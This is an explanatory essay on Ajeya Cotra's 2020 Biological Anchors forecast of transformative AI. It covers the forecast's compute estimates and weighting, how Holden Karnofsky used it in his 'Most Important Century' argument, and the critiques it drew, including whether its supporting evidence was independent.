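# The Biological Anchors Forecast in Public Arguments for Transformative AI This Century

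## What the 2020 report estimated

*Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, or Bio Anchors for short, is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra circulated in September 2020. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the dangers of AI, among other causes. She estimated when somebody might build transformative AI, the foundation's term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She gave probabilities for dates over the rest of the century, with even odds by about 2050. People who work on the question call such a set of probabilities a timeline. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called the report "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s".

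Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. Scott Alexander (2022) estimated that the foundation had $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing harm. Its view of when transformative AI would arrive therefore mattered to many grants.

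Cotra wrote the report primarily to inform those grants. In May 2021 she told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that the foundation wanted to know whether there was a convincing case that the chance of transformative AI within ten to twenty years was in the tens of percent or higher. Its leader, Holden Karnofsky, had written in 2016 that the chance was at least 10% by 2036. Cotra said that if she had found no plausible way for transformative AI to arrive in the next thirty years, the foundation would have talked less about AI and turned to slower work, for instance with high-school students or political parties. She also called the near-term question "persuasion relevant", because a good account of how AI could arrive soon would help persuade other people.

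Cotra defines AI as transformative if it makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. The better-known term artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a program that can do everything a human can do as well as a human does it. Cotra told Filan that the foundation preferred to define the target by its effects because this avoids arguments about whether the machine is one program or many, or whether it can love.

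### Counting the arithmetic

Engineers produce a modern AI system by training a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that start at random values. They show the network an example, compare its response with the right one, and adjust the parameters so that the response would have been slightly better. Then they repeat this an enormous number of times. Researchers measure the arithmetic this takes in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, a one followed by twenty-three zeros.

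Earlier forecasters estimated the computation needed to run a human-level AI rather than to train one. In 1988 the AI scientist Hans Moravec estimated the processing power of the human brain, extrapolated the growth of computers, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. According to Scott Alexander, computers reached that level of processing power in 2008, but human-level AI did not appear. Cotra told Filan that forecasts of this type left out the computation needed to find the right program once a computer exists that could run it. Training is the search for that program, and it takes vastly more computation than running the finished system.

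Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train one "transformative model", a single AI system that would transform the economy if copied and used widely. She chose a single model because companies already build AI in a similar way and because one can try to estimate the computation needed to train it. She did not think it was the only route to that economic change, or even the most likely one.

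### The brain as a yardstick

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology and called each one a biological anchor. Most of them start from the computing power of the human brain, for which she relied on a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Each fires roughly once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one FLOP, so the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second.

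Many people find this too simple and suspect that nerve cells do a lot of hidden computing inside. Cotra replied that the brain has about a thousand synapses per nerve cell, so the processing inside a cell would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as one synapse firing to change the total. Carlsmith still allowed anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Cotra considered the estimate of the brain's computation the most important number in the forecast because every anchor depends on it.

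Cotra raised the figure tenfold for a machine, to 10^16. Products of evolution tend to beat human designs (an eye has far better resolution than a camera and takes far fewer resources to make), and she assumed human engineers were about a factor of 100 behind. She reduced the adjustment to tenfold because a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does. A second comparison, between existing AI and animals with similar computing power, seems shakier. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, uses about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and Cotra judged the two about equally sophisticated. Scott Alexander wondered what that could mean, since bees and AlphaStar do such different things.

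### From a brain-sized network to a training run

The report used measurements of existing networks to estimate the compute needed to train a model from the compute needed to run it. A network that performs 10^16 FLOP per second of human-speed work would have roughly 10^15 parameters, compared with 10^11 for GPT-3. Based on studies of how data requirements grow with network size, chiefly a 2020 study of language models, the report estimated that such a network would need more than ten trillion training examples.

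The length of one example is harder to estimate. Cotra called it the effective horizon length, or how long a model has to act before it gets a signal about whether it did well. A language model gets feedback after every word, a StarCraft program after a ten-minute game, and an animal, if one thinks of evolution as training, after a lifetime in which it either reproduced or didn't. If H is the effective horizon length in seconds, her estimate for training comes to about H × 10^30 FLOP.

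Cotra had no measurement of the horizon length H for a transformative task. Writing a good book might need a long horizon if the skill can be learned only by writing whole books, or a short one if it is mostly a matter of adding one good sentence after another. She therefore used three ranges of H as separate anchors, each a thousand times longer than the last.

Three more anchors take other routes:

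- **A human lifetime.** Multiply the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the billion or so seconds it takes to grow up and the result is 10^24 FLOP, barely more than GPT-3 used. Cotra adjusted this upwards by several factors of ten, on the ground that human-made learning methods are worse than a child's.
- **The genome.** This anchor assumes a network that computes as much per second as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and that learns over long horizons as evolution did.
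- **Evolution.** This one adds up all the computation in all animal brains since the first nerve cells: about 10^16 seconds, times 10^20 animals alive at any moment, times 10^5 FLOP per second each. The average animal in the sum is roughly a nematode worm, because larger creatures are too few to matter.

Cotra then weighted each anchor by her probability that it describes the way to train a transformative model with the least computation. The medians in the table come from very wide distributions.

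| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

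Summaries of the draft differ on some figures. A 2022 explainer by the research group Epoch AI, on which Cotra gave feedback, reverses the weights of the short and long horizons, and some of its medians differ by a factor of ten. In both versions, the medium horizon has the most weight, and the three neural-network anchors together have 65%.

Cotra described the weighting to Filan as the "most subjective and fraught part" of the work, and most of the criticism she received concerned it. She gave less weight to the lifetime anchor because every model so far had needed far more practice than a human to learn a task, and to the genome anchor because nobody has had much success building networks of that shape. She also cut the probability of very cheap routes, on the rough market argument that if a transformative model had cost a million dollars to train in 2020, somebody would almost certainly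 have trained one. People who expected transformative AI within five years objected that this ruled out their view in advance, and she conceded that it partly did. When she gave all the anchors equal weight instead, the probability of transformative AI within thirty years hardly changed, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years, which her employer cared about most, changed a good deal.

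### When somebody could pay for it

A requirement in FLOP becomes a date once one knows how much FLOP a buyer can afford. Cotra projected three trends up to 2100.

The first was the price of computing, which she assumed would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling a further millionfold. That is about half the progress of the previous seventy-five years, measured in factors of ten.

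Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and the cost to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. For comparison, the Manhattan Project took about 0.5% of American GDP at its height. Some readers told her the 1% ceiling was absurdly high, while others said it was far below what a rational buyer would pay for transformative AI.

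The third trend was algorithmic progress, in which better methods get the same result with less computation. Cotra's main source, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score at recognising images had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every sixteen months. She chose a slower rate for most anchors, a halving every two to three years, because researchers can aim directly at a fixed test and nobody could yet do that for a transformative task. She also set a limit for each anchor on how far such progress could go, though she told Filan she had "basically nothing to go on". She warned in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the forecast's later trouble to this input.

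For each year, the model divides the 2020 FLOP requirement by the gain from better algorithms, and multiplies that year's largest budget by the FLOP that a dollar buys. The model's probability for the year is the probability that the reduced requirement is no larger than the FLOP the budget buys. Only the 2020 requirement has a probability distribution, while algorithmic progress, the largest budget and FLOP per dollar each have a single value for each year.

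In rounded figures, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon run in the table would have cost $3 × 10^17, or hundreds of thousands of trillions of dollars. On Cotra's trends, by 2050 better algorithms cut the computation required about a thousandfold and computing becomes about 4,000 times cheaper. The run then costs roughly $75 billion, well below the spending ceiling of several hundred billion. The long-horizon run would have cost more than 3,000 times as much in 2020. Even with a ten-thousandfold gain from algorithms, it would cost around $25 trillion in 2050, far more than any buyer could pay. Two readers can therefore agree on every trend and still reach forecasts decades apart if one assumes a medium horizon and the other a long one.

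### The odds by year

With Cotra's weights, the probability of transformative AI reaches about 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The year 2052 is the median, not the most likely year or a prediction that transformative AI will arrive then. Half of the probability falls later, including about a fifth for after 2100 or never.

Cotra also ran the model with the most aggressive and most conservative inputs she found plausible. The aggressive inputs move the median earlier, to about 2040, and the conservative ones move it later, to about 2090, though some accounts of the draft put the later date at 2080. So even on her own assumptions, a reasonable person could have defended any median in that range.

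Changing a single input moves the forecast less than one might expect. Cotra changed a few in the spreadsheet while Filan interviewed her. With no algorithmic progress at all, the chance by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%, and the chance by 2100 fell to 60%. With spending that doubled every year, the chance by 2036 rose from 20% to 25%. Scott Alexander changed half a dozen inputs at once to match his own opinions, some favouring an earlier date and others a later one, and the median moved only to about 2065. His changes partly offset each other, so the small shift is not good evidence that the forecast is robust, and he did not test what happens if several inputs err in the same direction.

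### "Affordable" and "developed"

The curve describes when somebody could pay for a certain training run, and Cotra used it as a stand-in for when transformative AI arrives. She thought this could err either way. Developers might be able to afford the computing but lack the data or practice environments that the training requires. Or they might get there sooner, with many specialised systems that together bring about a transformation before any single AI model does. She judged that her forecasting model was probably too optimistic about the first few years after the report, which left little time to remove unforeseen obstacles, and too pessimistic about the distant future, by which time researchers would have found cheaper methods.

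Cotra thought the two roughly cancelled out near the median. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled her bottom line as about a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Those figures were also close to her personal view at the time, with everything taken into account.

All of this depends on a premise that she explained to Filan. Some amount of computation within the biological range must be enough that, if researchers had it today, they could work out within a few years how to train a transformative model. She said that someone who gives this premise a 10% chance will get at most a 10% chance of transformative AI this century from the forecast.

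Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field of AI safety, attacked the premise in a long essay of December 2021, which Scott Alexander summarises. Yudkowsky pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that machines will differ from brains as much in their use of computation as in their use of energy, so the amount a brain uses is no guide to the amount they will need. He also expected new methods that would not fit on a smooth curve of algorithmic progress. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher with ties both to Open Philanthropy and to Yudkowsky's own organisation, answered that computing power devoted to AI had historically grown by many factors of ten and human effort by only a few, and that most of the measured progress seemed to follow the computing. This is a fair defence of counting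 FLOP, but it does less to support the anchors, because it does not show that a brain, a genome or a billion years of evolution can determine how many FLOP are enough. Cotra addressed that worry mostly by making her distribution for the requirement wide, spanning about 22 factors of ten.

Cotra wrote in the report that she had not tried to model "exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* quoted this and observed that if regulation delayed progress by twenty years, every date in the forecast would look bad in hindsight.

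### A draft in a shared folder

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) came out as several online documents, with a Python model and a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own assumptions. Scott Alexander counted 169 pages, and Epoch AI counted more than 200 with the appendices. Cotra began with the concepts and the brain's computing power, and gave her estimated dates for transformative AI and her replies to objections in Part 4.

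Ajeya Cotra did most of the work on the report between May 2019 and July 2020. In September, after an internal review, she announced it on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI, in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*. She warned that the numbers were "very much in flux", that there might be errors, and that the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". She asked readers for feedback, and asked them not to spread the report in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter.

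Cotra had still not finished the draft when Filan asked about it in 2021, and she could not say when she would. She was tired of the project, and an official version would have needed more consultation. Some colleagues whose judgement she respected also feared that a polished report would attract attention in the technology industry and draw more money into building powerful AI, though she was not fully convinced.

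The first readers outside the foundation were at most a few thousand forum users, many of whom already knew the vocabulary. In December 2020, another user reposted Cotra's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum with her permission, noting that it might contain more jargon than usual. Readers unfamiliar with the jargon had no summary written for them until 2021, when Karnofsky included one in *Forecasting transformative AI*.

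## The forecast's place in Karnofsky's argument

That summary was one of eleven posts that Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, starting at the end of June 2021 and later collected as *The Most Important Century*. He had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence such as randomised trials, and by 2021 he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, that he and his colleagues were making very big decisions because of a belief that few people paid attention to. When he tried to explain the belief, he could not point to one place where it was written down.

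Karnofsky believed the twenty-first century could be the most important in human history. He meant partly that humans as we know them may stop being the main force in world events, because AI with its own aims, "digital people" (conscious minds that run as software), or something else takes over. He also meant that whatever takes over may build a stable civilisation that fills the galaxy for billions of years. He thought this could go many different ways, not necessarily good ones, and that people alive now may have the last chance to influence which.

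### From automated science to a decisive century

Karnofsky argues that AI able to do the work of science would bring explosive change, and that such AI is more likely than not to arrive this century. He concludes that this century may decide what happens for a very long time afterwards. Cotra's report supports the claim about when such AI will arrive.

Karnofsky set out the first step in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, in August 2021. There he described PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", which is an AI system or collection of systems that can do essentially everything humans now do to advance science and technology. One system might write papers and another check them for errors, while "manager" systems hand out the work. He chose this target partly to avoid the debate over AGI, since AI that is good enough at research need not match humans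 at everything else.

Karnofsky expected explosive change because of a feedback loop that he thinks drove most of economic history. More resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more resources. The loop broke around two hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous. The world economy has since grown by a few per cent a year. Computers now help with research, but the number of human researchers still limits its pace. PASTA would remove that limit, because AI that has ideas can also find cheaper ways to make more copies of itself. He thought the economy might then grow by 100% or more a year.

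Karnofsky later decided that this was the weakest point in the series. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, from October 2021, he asked what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of the work that scientific progress requires. The remaining 1% might still have to wait for people, which would limit how fast everything else could go.

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds. If it arrives, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in the world. If that also happens, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that their successors could create a lasting galactic civilisation. Multiplying these gives a probability of at least a third for the end of human predominance and at least a sixth for all three steps. He summarised them by giving the hypothesis, in its weaker or stronger form, a probability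 of 15–30%.

Cotra's report is relevant only to the two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, since the two conditional probabilities are Karnofsky's own judgements. If that chance were only 20%, the same multiplication would give 10% and 5%.

### The table of evidence

In *AI Timelines*, the post that followed his summary of Cotra's report, Karnofsky gathered the evidence for the middle step in one table. It lists Cotra's report together with Carlsmith's on the brain, a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, and the philosopher William MacAskill's essay on whether we live at the "hinge of history", with a reply to it. The remaining entries are Open Philanthropy reports: Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) and his report on whether AI could cause explosive growth, David Roodman's extrapolation of economic history, and Luke Muehlhauser's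 study of past AI forecasts.

| Angle | Work by | What Karnofsky took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Grace and colleagues | About 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100; much later dates when the question was worded slightly differently |
| Biological anchors | Cotra, drawing on Carlsmith (Open Philanthropy) | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055, about 80% by 2100 |
| Burden of proof: any given century is unlikely to be the most important | MacAskill, and a reply | Many reasons to think this century is special, even before looking at AI |
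| Burden of proof: how long and how hard people have tried to build such AI | Davidson (Open Philanthropy) | 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060, 20% by 2100 |
| Burden of proof: economic growth | Roodman; Davidson (both Open Philanthropy) | Past growth, projected forward, becomes explosive (over 30% a year) between 2043 and 2065; economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century |
| Burden of proof: past hype about AI | Muehlhauser (Open Philanthropy) | Hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and people commonly exaggerate how strong it was |
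| Karnofsky's own forecast | – | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, about two thirds by 2100 |

Karnofsky used only the survey and the biological anchors to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. He used the other rows to judge how strong the evidence must be to justify believing such a strange claim, although Davidson's report also gives probabilities by year.

Karnofsky's forecast is close to the survey's and Cotra's, matching the survey at 2060 and falling a little below both at 2100. He did not say how he weighted his sources. An equal-weighted average of the survey, Cotra and Davidson would give roughly 40% by 2060 and 57% by 2100, so he must have given Davidson's figures less than equal weight. On Cold Takes he called the biological anchors framework "the main factor in my specific forecasts".

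In 2022 a small team of effective altruists checked the post for a training exercise in finding faults. Their write-up, *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, found that he had reported his sources accurately and that his forecast was consistent with them, but recommended that he state how much weight he gave each one. To test consistency, the team fitted a curve to each source's probabilities for 2036 and 2100 and used it to estimate the probabilities for the years between. The test was loose, since the curve for biological anchors gave only about a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2060, although Cotra's median was about 2050.

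### Most informative, but not very reliable

Karnofsky simplified Cotra's method to the question of how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things humans do, and when somebody could afford it. He replaced her effective horizon length with "task type", which he explained by how long a person has to think: a second to tell a dog from a cat, several minutes to solve a logic puzzle, and perhaps months to write a scientific paper. Karnofsky reported that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious.

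Karnofsky estimated that training such a model on a long task in 2021 would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. He concentrated on the neural-network anchors, which contribute most to the result, and told readers they did not need to know what each of the others meant. A general reader could follow the logic from this but would not learn how Cotra weighted the anchors.

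Karnofsky called the biological anchors forecast the most informative one he knew of, mainly because the alternatives were poor. It is hard to extrapolate from how impressive AI is becoming, because researchers who look at the same new result disagree about whether it is a breakthrough or a minor advance. AI also does not gain abilities in the order that children do. Computers beat the best human chess players long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats. Cotra started from measurable facts where she could and stated her assumptions where she could not, so other people can dispute each assumption separately and test it as AI develops.

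Karnofsky also thought that Cotra's framework fitted the AI of the time. By its estimates, large models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, and GPT-3 was a little smaller than a mouse's. This could explain why the previous decade's systems had seemed unimpressive, while GPT-3 could do many striking things but still fell far short of a person. The fit is weak evidence for the framework, since many other accounts of AI progress also imply that bigger models do more.

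Karnofsky considered the forecast less trustworthy than models of COVID-19 or the climate. Early in the pandemic, a person could foresee full hospitals with a simple, direct projection of the fast-growing case count. Climate models are complicated, but many experts have worked on them for decades. Cotra's model was both complicated and new. Karnofsky listed six extremely uncertain inputs that it relied on, including how to compare a network's size with a brain's and whether trial and error can teach a machine to do science.

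If anything, Karnofsky expected transformative AI sooner than the model implied. He thought researchers might well find cheaper ways to train such a system, and that Cotra had been too cautious about task type. He kept his own forecast close to hers because he prefers to err on the conservative side, toward a later date, when making such a bold claim.

### How much evidence the claim needs

When Karnofsky first encountered the idea of transformative AI this century, he thought it was too wild to accept without very good arguments. He came to disagree with that reaction and tried to work out what might justify it.

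One reason to doubt that this is the most important century is the number of centuries it competes with. Humans have existed for somewhere between 50,000 and five million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If our future is as long as our past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky said this was close to his own biggest source of hesitation.

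He answered that the present is not a random draw from all those centuries. If humanity has billions of years ahead, we are among the earliest people who will ever live. If humanity is likely to begin spreading through the galaxy within the next 100,000 years, each century in that period has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when this begins. He admitted that this probability was still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate. To close the gap, he pointed to other unusual facts about the present, for example that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history.

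*The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"* is a long critique by someone who read drafts of the series as a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It objects that Karnofsky never turned his list of unusual facts about the present into an argument, and did not show, for instance, that a century of fast growth is more likely to produce transformative AI. This seems right about the list, which makes the present look special without making any particular event more likely.

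Davidson's report does better here because it is about AI. He asked what somebody should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort went into it each year and that nobody had built AGI. He began with a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If it has risen on all N days so far, that chance is (N + 1)/(N + 2). If each year of AI research counts as a failed attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The chance of failing in all of the next sixteen years is then 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or about 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

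Davidson thought 20% was too high, because the rule gives an even chance of success in the very first year. He put that chance at 1 in 300, by analogy with other ambitious technologies, which lowered the probability by 2036 to 4%. He then also counted effort in researcher-years and in computation. Both were growing fast, so the next sixteen years would contain a large share of all the effort ever made, and the estimate rose. After weighting these versions by intuition and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

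Davidson's main conclusion was that 64 years of failure to build AGI are weak evidence about the next few decades. To assign AGI by 2036 a probability below about 5%, someone would need to have expected in 1956 that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Karnofsky described Davidson's probabilities as lower than his own, "but not much lower". That is fair if they are used as a starting point. Raising the probability of AGI by 2100 from 20% to two thirds means moving from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 2 to 1, which requires evidence eight times more likely if AGI arrives this century than if it does not. That is modest compared with closing a gap of a hundredfold or more. As a forecast, though, 20% is far below the 80% in Cotra's row. Karnofsky's evidence for a higher probability came mostly from Cotra's report.

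The growth reports are meant to answer a different worry, that the world does not change that fast. Growth has been steady for two centuries and has lately slowed in rich countries, and Karnofsky said this made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 or sooner. But growth sped up over most of history. Roodman projected that longer trend forward and got explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He warned against relying on the exact dates, because his model cannot accommodate a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. Davidson concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible.

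Karnofsky told one critic that he might put the chance of a growth explosion this century at 5–10% if he had only economic trends to go on, and that he went higher mainly because of analysis specific to AI.

Karnofsky concluded that past hype about AI was not much of a reason to demand extra evidence for a careful estimate today. Muehlhauser found that expectations of human-level AI were too high between 1956 and 1973, but that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect afterwards. A second wave of hype in the early 1980s was more about useful programs for narrow purposes. This history contradicts the common assumption that experts have wrongly predicted human-level AI in every decade.

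### How independent the rows are

*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* pointed out that six of the nine works Karnofsky listed came from Open Philanthropy. This matters because several lines of evidence that agree are stronger than one only if they could have disagreed. Karnofsky disclosed beneath the table that he was the foundation's co-chief executive, and he made the same disclosure in his posts on the burden of proof and on biological anchors.

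The people involved also overlapped. Davidson thanked Cotra, Carlsmith, Grace, Muehlhauser, Roodman and MacAskill for comments on his report, a list that includes at least one author from every other row of the table. He also thanked Karnofsky. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, his overview of the argument, Karnofsky wrote that he had "few-to-no claims to originality". He traced much of his thinking to Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and most of the rest to the foundation's researchers.

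None of this means that the authors copied one another's numbers. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, Cotra reasoned from the inner workings of AI, while Davidson deliberately set most of that knowledge aside. Their results are also far apart, which suggests that the foundation's staff did not just report what its leaders expected. But Davidson's independent method does not support Karnofsky's figure of two thirds, because its result is much lower. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an online discussion, a participant with some inside knowledge of the foundation recalled that Cotra's was its only report on timelines to give a median about thirty years away.

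That leaves the survey as the main outside support for Cotra's dates. Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the answers imply about a 50% chance by 2060. But they also asked a smaller group when all occupations could be fully automated, which should be nearly the same event, and the median answer was around 2138. The median for automating AI research was around 2104.

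In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky took these contradictions as a sign that the researchers had not thought very hard. He called the survey consistent with his forecast but perhaps not very informative. PASTA means the automation of research, so the question about AI research seems closer to it than the general question does, but the median answer to the AI research question falls outside this century. The survey therefore supports Cotra's dates only if one relies on the general question.

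The rows also cover different events. Cotra forecasts a tenfold increase in economic growth, Davidson forecasts AGI, and the survey covers machines that outdo human workers at everything. Karnofsky argued in a footnote that all of these are at least as demanding as PASTA, so the figures should if anything understate the chance of PASTA. The 2022 team mostly agreed, but wanted to know why he thought the size of the difference did not matter.

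Open Philanthropy had an interest in the answer because it had put a great deal of money into AI safety, and a low probability of transformative AI this century would have made much of that spending look like a mistake. Karnofsky had also suspected that the hypothesis was true for several years before his staff wrote the reports. But he commissioned outside reviews and published most of them. Machine-learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed the one on explosive growth, and academics who work on probability reviewed Davidson's report on priors. Nobody had reviewed Roodman's or Muehlhauser's reports. Karnofsky acknowledged that some reviewers disagreed on significant points, but he did not think they had shown that any report contradicted a clear expert consensus.

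Karnofsky also had a family connection to the AI industry. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was one of the readers he thanked for comments on early drafts, and she co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021 with her brother Dario and others. By the time of *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, an episode of a podcast hosted by Spencer Greenberg, Karnofsky had joined Anthropic's technical staff and was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable.

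### The missing experts

Readers who accepted every row of Karnofsky's table could still wonder why so few experts were saying the same thing. He agreed that no expert consensus supported him, but he thought none opposed him either. The question has no academic field of its own. It draws on AI, neuroscience, economics, history and probability theory, and no job or qualification makes someone an expert on all of it. He did not want to leave the question to AI researchers alone, since building a technology is different from forecasting it. He compared relying on them to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

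Karnofsky then set out a sceptical case that he had some sympathy with. The sceptic thinks the claim sounds like self-delusion and does not trust himself to judge such wild topics. He sees that the few people who discuss them are similar to one another and cut off from outsiders, and suspects that the whole thing may be a story clever people tell themselves about their place in history. Karnofsky conceded that the discussion was too small, too uniform and too insular. He rejected only the sceptic's conclusion, which was to ignore the hypothesis until hundreds or thousands of experts had criticised one another's work and reached the sort of agreement that exists on climate change.

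One of Karnofsky's three reasons for not waiting for the science to develop was lack of time. He feared that transformative AI could arrive like a slower COVID-19 with higher stakes, where the best available analysis shows what is coming but institutions have no routine for it. He also asked readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and that climate science did not exist. Waiting decades for the science before cutting emissions would be a bad idea. This argument works only for readers who already give the hypothesis a fair probability, which sceptics do not. However, the probability need not be high, since a 10% chance of something so large within fifteen years would be reason enough to start preparing.

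Another reason was that publicity might expose the flaw in the argument, if there is one. Karnofsky cited Cunningham's Law, the saying that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues had first talked to AI researchers and economists, but could not state the case precisely enough for anyone to refute it. They then wrote the reports and paid for reviews, after which he believed the hypothesis more strongly. He reasoned that if people with devastating objections had stayed away because the idea seemed silly, the best way to attract them was to make it better known and more influential.

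The critic from the Future of Humanity Institute thought it would not work, because good criticism takes a lot of effort and a critic of vague work has to make it precise before attacking it. Many will not bother, and readers may then take their silence as a sign that the work is sound. Karnofsky never defined how to measure the importance of a century, so nobody can show that this one falls short. This is less of a problem for Cotra's forecast, because she published a numerical model whose inputs anyone could change.

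Critics came forward, but the best-known early ones came from the same small community. Yudkowsky had helped to found the field, and the 2022 team was taking part in an effective-altruist training programme. Even the critic from Oxford had received some funding from Open Philanthropy while working on the essay. This gives some support to Karnofsky's prediction that publicity draws criticism, but much less to the hope that it would draw in outside experts.

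Publicity might also do harm. The 2022 team cited a warning by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues that confident forecasts of imminent human-level AI could lead developers to neglect safety as they race to be first. The team thought this particular forecast was more likely to slow people down than to hurry them.

Karnofsky's last reason was that ignoring whatever lacks a robust consensus is a bad general rule. Anyone who follows it will never be among the first to act on an important problem, and if everybody followed it, it is hard to see how a true but unpopular idea could gain acceptance. People used to tell him at GiveWell that insisting on randomised trials would rule out some of the best opportunities to do good, and he had come to agree. He was willing to accept some risk of deluding himself "in exchange for doing the right thing when it counts most".

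Karnofsky pointed out that most people who have believed their cause would decide the future were wrong. He replied that one has to look at the arguments, and that readers who had followed the series that far were in a good position to do so. The critic answered with a point from the economist Philip Trammell. When an argument is a long chain of plausible but imprecise steps, sceptics give up at different steps. Those who reach the end know an answer to each sceptic's particular objection and feel very secure, even though most people who tried the argument rejected it. On this view, someone judging only by the arguments ignores the evidence that other people lost interest halfway.

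## Why a claim about the century was easier to defend than a year

Some of the sceptics Karnofsky met did not understand why he gave any weight to the biological anchors. In November 2021 he wrote a post for them, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, in which he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He argued that Cotra's report is still useful for working out which forecasts are reasonable, even though it cannot pinpoint the year transformative AI will arrive. He thought Cotra mostly shared this interpretation.

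Earlier that year Cotra had told Filan that people should have been very uncertain about the date before her report and should remain so after it. She was more troubled that so many people thought either that human-level AI would arrive any day, because a computer as powerful as a brain had become cheap, or that it was perhaps seventy years away, because current methods would never get there. Her report gave reasons to take the dates in between seriously.

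### Two concessions

Karnofsky conceded that transformative AI would almost certainly not come from the single brute-force training run in Cotra's calculation. He expected narrow systems to be useful at a few tasks first and to attract money. Companies would then collect data on how people used these systems and learn what limited their usefulness. The systems would become less narrow, partly through better designs, until some combination of them could automate enough research to be transformative.

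He also conceded that the calculation assumes computing power is the only serious obstacle, which is probably wrong. Developers might lack the data or practice environments, as Cotra had warned, and trial and error might not work at all for some tasks. But a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could make the giant training run unnecessary. Karnofsky contrasted the forecast with climate models, whose builders try to estimate every major factor that will push the temperature up or down, whereas Cotra left out factors that anyone could identify at the time and that were almost certain to matter.

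Cotra admitted in the report that she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" when she judged that these omissions cancelled out near the median. Nobody could calculate whether they did, so the year 2050 was less well supported than it appeared from the spreadsheet.

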